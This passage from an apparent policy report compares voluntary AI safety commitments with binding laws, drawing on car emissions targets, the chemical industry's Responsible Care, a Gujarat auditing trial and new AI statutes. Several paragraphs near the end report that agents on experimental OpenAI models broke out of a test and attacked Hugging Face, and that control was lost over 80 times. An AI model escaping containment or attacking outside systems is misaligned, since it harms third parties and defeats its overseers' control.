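One of Anthropic's threshold changes may matter sooner. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new policy removes that threshold and keeps a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one year. The corresponding safety argument is now a recommendation to the industry.

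Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks from its policy without explaining why. Those risks remain in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's law and other regulations. This is a small but direct example of how voluntary commitments differ from legally required ones, since the company could narrow its voluntary policy whenever it liked.

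Criticism of the retreat peaked in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, announced on 18 November (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026), said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, also signed.

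The statement is evidence of how much trust Anthropic had lost, but it adds no facts about the company's conduct. The February change can fairly be called "weakened" commitments, but it was not made "quietly", because Anthropic published a long explanation the same day. "Quietly" does describe how commitments disappeared from its website a year earlier.

### Restricted and delayed releases in 2026

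In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to everyone. No competitor had matched the model's hacking abilities in AISI's tests. Anthropic limited it to Project Glasswing, in which selected companies and agencies would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to hold back its most powerful model. Version 3.0, published only two months earlier, had removed the policy's references to cyber operations, so Anthropic's main voluntary promise no longer covered the danger that led it to restrict the release. Concern about the damage is the obvious explanation, but a restricted release also attracts publicity, pleases large customers and lowers the risk of being blamed for an attack.

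The US government imposed the later restrictions on Anthropic's models. On 12 June it ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its advanced models, including that of its own foreign employees, according to the German broadcaster DW. Two weeks later it allowed the release of Mythos 5, but only to selected, trusted American companies and agencies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's approach volatile. Fable 5, which Anthropic says has stronger safeguards, became available worldwide on 1 July. The government lifted its restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. It reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic did not keep these commitments.

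OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 that June after two White House offices asked it to restrict the launch while the administration worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had made such a request before a release. OpenAI said the limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model". The request was not an order, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse, so OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence of what it would have done alone.

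In August OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra to strengthen its security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A delay gives rivals time, and nobody is known to have ordered this one. But it came less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, and one day after a senator wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding details of their security. OpenAI may have delayed because it took the incident seriously, because it feared the political consequences of another incident, or both. If fear of regulation contributed, the delay is partly evidence that a credible threat of regulation is useful.

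In the most recent example, on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they were withholding their methods. They gave up some scientific credit, at least for a time. But they had no product to delay, and neither fell behind the other because they acted together.

### Rivalry and the other explanations

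Most of these cases have at least one plausible explanation besides competition. The companies have records that would help determine which explanations are correct, but they rarely publish them.

| Conduct | Explanation other than rivalry | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a week | Leaders honestly expected it to pass | How often OpenAI had moved a launch because tests needed longer |
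| OpenAI cut testing from months to days | Automation did more in less time | Attempts and hours of expert work for each model |
| Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro card late | Carelessness, or a habit of documenting only final versions | The dates when Google finished its tests and drafted the card |
| Anthropic dropped its pause pledge | Thresholds were too ambiguous to apply | Internal estimates of how long a pause would last and what it would cost |
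| Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview | Publicity, or fear of blame for an attack | The sales Anthropic expected to lose |

Critics usually give carelessness too little attention. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised". In a company like that, a promise can lapse without anyone deciding to break it. A penalty might still help by giving the company a reason to put somebody in charge of its promises, but a public list of who is responsible for each one would also help.

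Political and commercial pressures can also weaken promises when no rival is about to launch. Axios reported in July 2026 that companies that had once broadly prohibited military work were now seeking it. A rule that applied equally to every developer would not remove the incentive to win government contracts, which is different from the pressure to beat a competitor to market.

The people who run these companies seem to believe that competition limits what they can do alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Asking for these tools requires a company to give up much less than slowing down today would, so the statement is better evidence of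 what the signatories think about the incentives than of what they would sacrifice.

No one can estimate from these cases how often companies keep their promises. Shortened tests become public when employees talk to reporters, so a company whose staff stay quiet is missing from these cases. Critics can spot a missing report from outside, which may be why those cases are so well documented. Companies announce their own restraint, especially when it makes them look good, but one that finishes its tests and launches two weeks late may attract no attention. Anthropic appears often partly because it wrote a detailed policy and published a log of every change, which gives critics more to find than a vague policy would.

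A researcher could do better by collecting testing periods and report dates for every major model and comparing them with rivals' launches. If testing was consistently shorter when a competitor was about to release something, the pattern would be hard to explain by carelessness or automation. Many companies would have to disclose more before anyone could make this comparison properly.

No company in these cases broke a precise promise when a rival's launch was near. OpenAI's promise set no minimum testing time, Google's set no date for its report, and Anthropic changed its pledge before it came due. More specific wording would have made the OpenAI and Google disputes much easier to settle, even without a law.

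That last case shows a weakness that better wording alone can't fix. Under Anthropic's policy, the board can approve a change and the company can publish it on the day it takes effect. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, and by 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4. A company could promise six months' notice before weakening a commitment, which would give customers, employees and legislators time to object, but it could withdraw that promise too unless a law or contract made it binding.

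## Voluntary programmes and binding rules in other industries

In 1998 the European carmakers' trade association voluntarily promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The carmakers missed that target. The average new car in the EU emitted about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 and still emitted about 154 in 2008.

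In 2009 the EU passed a law that set a 2015 target for new cars of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre on average. It gave each manufacturer its own target and fined those that missed it. A company whose cars averaged 10 grams over its target would owe €710 for every car it sold. The industry's average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early. The average had fallen by about 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008, and it fell by about 5 grams a year over the next five years.

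This comparison of a promise with a law is close to fair, because the industry, the pollutant and the laboratory test were the same, and both targets were numbers with dates. The law worked better, but it was also more specific on one point. It held each company responsible for its own cars, whereas the promise covered the average for the whole association, so no single carmaker was responsible for missing it. Several governments had also begun to tax cars according to their emissions, which contributed to the law's better result.

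The official figures also overstate the law's effect. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared them with the fuel that drivers used. In 2001 cars emitted less than 10% more on the road than in the laboratory, but by 2015 they emitted about 40% more. The test procedure let manufacturers pump up the tyres, start with a full battery and leave out heavy optional equipment. If a carmaker cuts its official figure from 150 grams to 120, a fall of 20%, but its cars go from emitting 20% more than that figure on the road to 40% more, road emissions fall only from 180 grams to 168, or about 7%.

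The gap had started to widen while the target was still voluntary, so the law did not create the problem, but a large fine gave companies more reason to exploit the test. The EU had set the target carefully but left the rules for measuring it loose, and it began to replace the test only in 2017, after the deadline had passed. A law that required AI companies to pass a test based on a fixed list of attacks would invite the same behaviour.

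### The chemical industry's vaguer promise

The American chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, set no numerical targets. The industry's main trade association started it in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which functions companies had to perform and which specialists they had to employ, but let them choose their own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and King and Lenox (2000) pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

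Members assessed their own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied mainly on embarrassment, for example by letting chief executives at a closed meeting see whose company was lagging.

King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. The comparison was possible because the federal government had collected reports on toxic releases from both members and non-members since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

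Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members began improving faster while members continued at their old pace. One possible reason is that campaigners turned their attention to companies outside the programme. Membership can act as a "smoke screen", in King and Lenox's phrase, because it makes good and bad companies look alike.

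The finding that members improved more slowly is fragile. When King and Lenox used a method that compares each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected that this method relied on the few plants whose membership changed. They also thought the data on factory output were poor, since a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the ratio of new to old output as 0.8, 8 or 80. Their own analysis, which ran to 2001 and did more to correct for which companies chose to join, still found no overall reduction in pollution from membership and some signs of an increase. It is fairly safe to conclude that Responsible Care did not make its members cut pollution faster in these years, but whether it slowed them down is much less certain.

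The evidence on accidents is more favourable to the programme. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the figure at only 0.66 accidents. The large gap is a reason not to rely on either number, but both methods found that membership reduced accidents, and even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

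A plausible reason the same promise reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. This fits the economic models, in which a company has more reason to prevent harm to itself than to strangers.

Accidents also threatened the industry's shared reputation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical firms grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank once the programme existed. A programme can therefore give its members the protection they most want without reducing pollution.

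### Adding outside certification

From 2005, Responsible Care required every member to be certified by an independent auditor. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King recalls that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

Two studies looked for benefits from certification in emissions and accidents, two of the most natural places to expect them, and neither found a statistically discernible difference on average. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members' emissions with those of other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison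 for accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results don't prove that the effect was zero, particularly for accidents, which are rare.

Evidence is more favourable for ISO 14001, an international standard that requires a company to have a system for managing its environmental effects, which an outside body certifies. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, which used data on thousands of American factories, found that the standard attracted companies with better environmental records and that they improved further after adopting it. Such gains may be modest. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, describes a well-regarded study by Prakash and Potoski in which certified factories were out of compliance with the law for only about one week less than other factories.

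This may be partly because an ISO 14001 certifier checks that a company has goals, procedures and a way of correcting failures. A company can have all of these and still have high emissions. The 2026 accord's audits of company controls have a similar weakness.

Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that participants' environmental performance was better in programmes with more rigorous rules and institutions. A smaller meta-analysis by Darnall and Sides (2008) had found that participants overall improved no more than non-participants. The two results are compatible if most programmes are lax. However, a comparison between programmes can't establish that strict rules caused the gains, because companies willing to accept strict rules may already have planned to improve.

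Resources (2007) reported gains ranging from zero to 28% across the programmes it compared, and from zero to 10% for those concerned with energy. Matisoff (2015), in *Sources of specification errors in the assessment of voluntary environmental programs*, argues that the usual methods may miss some of the benefit because they adjust for the changes through which a programme works. For instance, if joining led a company to hire environmental engineers, comparing it only with companies that employ as many engineers would hide the gain.

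### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the law had required highly polluting plants there to submit an outside audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. A plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

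Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the audit system was largely corrupt. Many auditors were probably skipping some measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit and a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Independent engineers re-measured pollution at ordinary plants and found that for 29% of readings, the auditor had reported a level within the legal limit when the true level was above it. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked believable.

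For the trial, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system for two years. For the other group, they changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of doing the work.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
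- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False passes fell by 80%, from 29% of readings to about 6%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more truthfully under the new terms than under the old ones, so the trial probably hadn't just recruited more honest people.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution from plants in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. That estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants, and capping their readings reduces it by between a third and almost a half. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened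 closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

The trial can't separate the effects of the four changes, because the plants in the reformed group got all of them. There is some evidence that the bonus for accuracy mattered by itself, since auditors reported sharply more pollution at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. The regulator was convinced enough to require random assignment of auditors in its new guidelines in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

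The trial is evidence that a legal duty to hire an auditor can produce worthless audits for more than a decade, and that changing details such as who pays the auditor can fix much of the problem. It is not evidence that laws work better than promises, because both groups were under the same legal duty to be audited, with the same severe penalties.

### AI companies that hire their own auditors

The six companies in the 2026 accord are to choose their own external auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. An auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient. Even an honest auditor can ask for less access or accept a company's explanation too readily. Outside reviewers of AI companies don't always give in to this pressure, and METR has published harsh findings about companies whose consent it needs, but a system that depends on auditors ignoring their own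 interests is fragile.

Each of the four changes has a possible counterpart for AI, with its own difficulty.

| Change in Gujarat | Counterpart for AI companies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A public body assigns each company an auditor from an approved list | Few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and some may also work for its rivals |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Companies pay into a common fund, which pays the auditors | Nobody knows yet how long a thorough audit takes |
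| Repeat measurements | A second team repeats a random fifth of the tests | Two honest teams can get different results |
| Pay for accuracy | Auditors earn more if they find flaws that somebody has planted | Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones |

AI differs most from waste water in the last two rows. In Gujarat, the engineers could return to the same pipe, use the same equipment and get a number to compare with the auditor's. A second team could check some facts in an AI company's audit in much the same way, such as whether a monitor reads every training run or which employees can access the model weights. It would be harder for them to check a judgment that a model is unlikely to deceive its users. One way to test an auditor's judgment is to plant flaws for the auditor to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman that proposes something similar, in which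 the person who hires an inspector secretly changes the thing to be inspected and sees whether the inspector reports the change.

A truthful audit must also reach someone with the power to act on it. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because the reports went to a regulator that could shut them down. Under the accord, the reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

Audited companies hired their own auditors in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, including ISO 14001 certification and financial accounting. The AI companies have therefore copied normal practice. The trial suggests that this practice works poorly, at least where nobody checks the auditors' work, though it tested only one system in one Indian state. Gujarat's reform cost roughly $1,300 a plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300.

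### Promises with a regulator behind them

Voluntary programmes seem to work best when companies expect a law to follow if they fail. In the early 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. These targets were as specific as the carmakers' promise, and the EPA declared in 1996 that releases had fallen by half.

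Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall the programme caused, and Coglianese and Nash review several of the studies. Khanna and Damon credited the programme with a 28% reduction over its first three years, probably the strongest result for any programme of this type. Vidovic and Khanna found that companies had made most of the cuts before the programme began. Those cuts could count towards the targets because the baseline was 1988, two years before the launch. Gamper-Rabindran found that the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared once she excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals that binding rules already required companies to phase out.

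Companies also faced a threat of regulation, since the EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the chemicals on the 33/50 list before it launched the programme. Companies cut their releases more in states with many members of environmental groups, perhaps because stricter rules were more likely there. Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes work best under such a threat, and that even then most of their effects are small. The programme may have let companies act earlier and more cheaply than a law would have. But if they acted because they expected a law, their voluntary cuts were partly a result of the threat of regulation.

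Mexican officials turned to a voluntary programme for tanneries because they lacked the means to enforce mandatory rules, and the same weakness undermined the programme. Chile negotiated agreements with companies in several industries, and these included clear targets, deadlines, sanctions and monitoring by trade associations. Coglianese and Nash report that researchers attribute Chile's success to those terms and to its relatively strong environmental regulation. A government that asks companies for promises because it can't pass or enforce a law faces the same problem as Mexico.

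Companies can receive public recognition from a voluntary programme without performing well. Performance Track, the flagship of the EPA's later schemes, was supposed to recognise environmental leaders, but the agency's inspector general found that some participants had more violations and toxic releases than their industry's average, and that many had not met their commitments. In the Department of Energy's separate greenhouse gas register, companies reported reductions while their total emissions rose, because they could choose which projects to report.

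The best-known success for self-regulation is in nuclear power. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. According to King and Lenox, Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute assesses its members' plants and, unlike the chemical association, could in extreme cases give its assessments to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet". It did so twice, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

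This is good evidence that an industry can police itself when there is a powerful regulator, but it doesn't show that self-policing works without one. The programme's effect is also harder to measure than in the chemical case. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every company joins such a programme at the same time, leaving no comparison group. Future studies of the AI commitments will have the same problem, because nearly all the leading American developers signed them.

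### How far the comparison extends to AI

The biggest difference between these industries and AI is measurement. A factory's releases are measured in pounds and a car's emissions in grams, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon in the same way. The chemical studies were possible only because a binding rule made companies report their emissions, whether or not they had promised anything. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no equivalent record covering the years before and after the 2023 promises.

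Some useful quantities in AI can be counted, such as serious incidents, days of testing, red-teamers' attempts and the time a company takes to fix a known flaw. These are more like the chemical industry's management practices than its emissions, so a company could score well on all of them and still release a dangerous model. Even in the car test, where the regulator had a physical quantity to measure, companies found ways to improve the reading faster than they improved the cars.

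King and Lenox could follow the same 246 chemicals for ten years, and the carmakers had a decade to meet their promise. Ten years in AI would cover many generations of models, so a legislature that waited for evidence of this quality would be regulating products that no longer existed. This favours acting sooner, but a fixed test also becomes outdated faster in AI, and Europe took eight years after passing its car law to begin replacing its test.

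The small number of frontier AI developers favours voluntary commitments. Coglianese and Nash stress that voluntary programmes usually attract few of the companies they are meant for. Performance Track had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of possible ones. The AI commitments, by contrast, covered most frontier developers from the first day. Developers in a small group can also monitor each other more easily, and each has a reason to care about the others' safety, because one company's disaster could bring public anger and new laws down on all of them, as happened to chemical companies after Bhopal.

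Competition law and rivalry may still prevent AI companies from policing each other as the nuclear operators did. Competition law often restricts how far an industry can punish its own members, a limit that King and Lenox also saw in the chemical industry. Regulation had reduced competition between nuclear operators, and a utility in Ohio lost no customers when it helped one in Florida run its reactor more safely. An AI company, however, may help a rival launch sooner if it shares what it has learned about making a powerful model safe to release.

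## What binding AI laws require and how they are enforced

Nobody in the United States can sue a company merely for breaking one of the 2023 commitments, because no statute made them legal duties. But a company that falsely tells the public it is keeping a commitment may be violating the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC has enforced this ban for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

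Vague wording makes it much harder for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to prove that a company's advertising is deceptive. Suppose a company advertises that six outside specialists attacked its model for 20 working days, but its invoices show that two specialists worked for three days. The advertisement and the invoices are most of the evidence the FTC needs. If the company had advertised "robust" red-teaming instead, the agency would have to establish what customers understand by "robust", and then that two people working for three days fell short of it. Courts also excuse "puffery", meaning boasts so general that no sensible buyer would rely on them.

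The FTC's first case against a company may not bring a fine. The agency usually obtains an order governing the company's future conduct, and the large penalties come if the company breaks that order. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order over broken privacy promises, which in effect turned a voluntary promise into a binding rule. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

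Securities law also distinguishes between vague and specific statements. In 2019 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by shareholders of the insurer Cigna, who had relied on general statements about its integrity and compliance. The court called part of this language a "textbook example" of puffery. Investors in Massey Energy sued after an explosion killed 29 people at one of its coal mines in 2010. A court let their case go ahead, and the statements at issue included published injury rates, which could be checked against the company's records. An AI company that sells shares to the public faces the same legal risk over what it tells investors about safety.

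A promise made at the White House is probably not a contract, since the government gave the companies nothing in exchange. A customer can write the same promise into a purchase agreement and sue if the seller breaks it, but this protects only the customer. A hospital that loses its records to someone else's AI agent has no contract to enforce, so it would have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. The developer's own safety policy could help show what care it considered reasonable. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the policy loose, although a company that followed a detailed policy would also have good evidence of its care.

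### The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The investigation became public on 30 September, one day after the companies signed the voluntary accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October, the agency sent each company a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages. It asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). With both kinds of document, investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what it did.

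*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi (2026) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). So far, the only public results are these demands for documents and testimony, and the FTC has announced no finding that either company broke the law.

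The investigation may still have affected the companies. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors on the day of the second demand, had warned them that the probe could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. Companies list many risks that never materialise, so the warning is weak evidence of what will happen. Anthropic had also predicted that the government would single it out for scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus appeared to confirm this. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the administration's AI task force, which supervises the accord. His dual role gives the accord some of the force its text lacks, but it also means that companies may fear displeasing the administration as much as breaking a promise.

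California has gone further than the FTC by suing OpenAI on 16 November over the July incident in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. The office also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

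Much of the case concerns what OpenAI had promised. The state alleges that the company told the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain the models. The state says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court has yet tested these allegations, but the assurances were fairly specific, and a court can check them against logs.

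The lawsuit also shows how hard it is to get evidence. California served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state now complains that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, had asked OpenAI for its response but had not yet received one. Even a slow and disputed subpoena is an advantage of law, because a voluntary promise gives outsiders no power to issue one.

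Other states have sued over harm to chatbot users. Florida sued first, on 1 June, accusing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, among other things. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). On 14 October eight more states sued in their own courts. Their attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, argue that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe even though the chatbot reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young people and that no system could be perfect.

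None of these cases depends on a law written for AI. Consumer protection law covers almost any false statement by a business, so it is useful against new products. It is less useful before a harm occurs, because it doesn't require a company to test anything. A company that made no promises about red-teaming and did none might not have deceived anyone.

### What the new laws require

Laws written for AI can require the testing itself. The table compares four of them with China's rules for generative AI, which rely on a separate testing standard.

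| | Main duty | How specific about testing | Outside check | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** (most capable general-purpose models) | Test adversarially, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Vague in the Act; a voluntary Code of Practice adds detail | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model; the Code usually expects independent evaluators | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
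| **California, SB 53** | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Low: the company chooses its tests and thresholds | None required, but the company must disclose its use of outside evaluators | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Low | A state office oversees developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
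| **Illinois, SB 315** | Similar to California's and New York's | Low | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Civil penalties | January 2027 |
| **China, generative AI measures and testing standard** | Assess a public chatbot's security and file with the regulator | High: minimum numbers of questions and numerical pass marks | The regulator reviews the filing | Orders to correct or suspend a service; fines under other laws | Measures since August 2023; national standard since November 2025 |

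The EU's AI Act goes furthest in requiring red-teaming. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must carry out and document adversarial testing, using protocols and tools that reflect "the state of the art". But the Act doesn't specify how many testers to use, how long they should work or which results should stop a release.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills some of the gaps. Its signatories must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they can't find anyone qualified. They must report a serious incident within two days if their model disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious security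 breach such as the theft of the model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. The Code differs from the 2023 commitments because a signatory that ignores it loses its easiest defence against a fine. But even under the Code, companies define their own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable. The main protection against a company setting lenient standards is the Commission's power to challenge those choices.

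The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has had this power for only four months, which is very little time for a contested case. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, it opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. If AI cases take as long, companies will have replaced the models several times before the Commission reaches a decision.

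Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, as the country's first law regulating frontier developers. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must explain in their frameworks how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduce that risk, secure their model weights and use outside assessors. The law also protects employees who report dangers and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

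New York's law sets the same revenue threshold but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state had opened registration for developers by November. Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The first audits are more than a year away, and their value will depend largely on who picks and pays the auditors, as the trial in Gujarat showed.

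### China's pass marks

China's standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets the kind of numerical testing requirements that Western laws lack. A provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The 5% limit is sensible because without it a chatbot could pass by refusing everything.

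The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended, so a provider doesn't break the law simply by departing from its numbers. But separate binding measures require providers whose chatbots could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator. Regulators use the standard when they review those filings, so a company that wants to launch has a strong reason to meet it, and for much of the market the standard works almost like a rule.

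The standard is also good evidence that a precise test can measure the wrong thing. Its first group of risks concerns content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. A test for political obedience can be just as exact as a test for help with cyberattacks. The pass mark is also low for dangerous content, since a model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The provider also writes its own test questions. A model that passes could still fail quickly against attackers who adapt, as most of the defences Nasr and colleagues re-tested did. Critics can at least see these flaws because the standard includes specific numbers.

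### Companies that write their own rules

SB 53 is binding, but it leaves most of its content to the companies, which must then follow the rules they choose. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul frameworks, said of the companies that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

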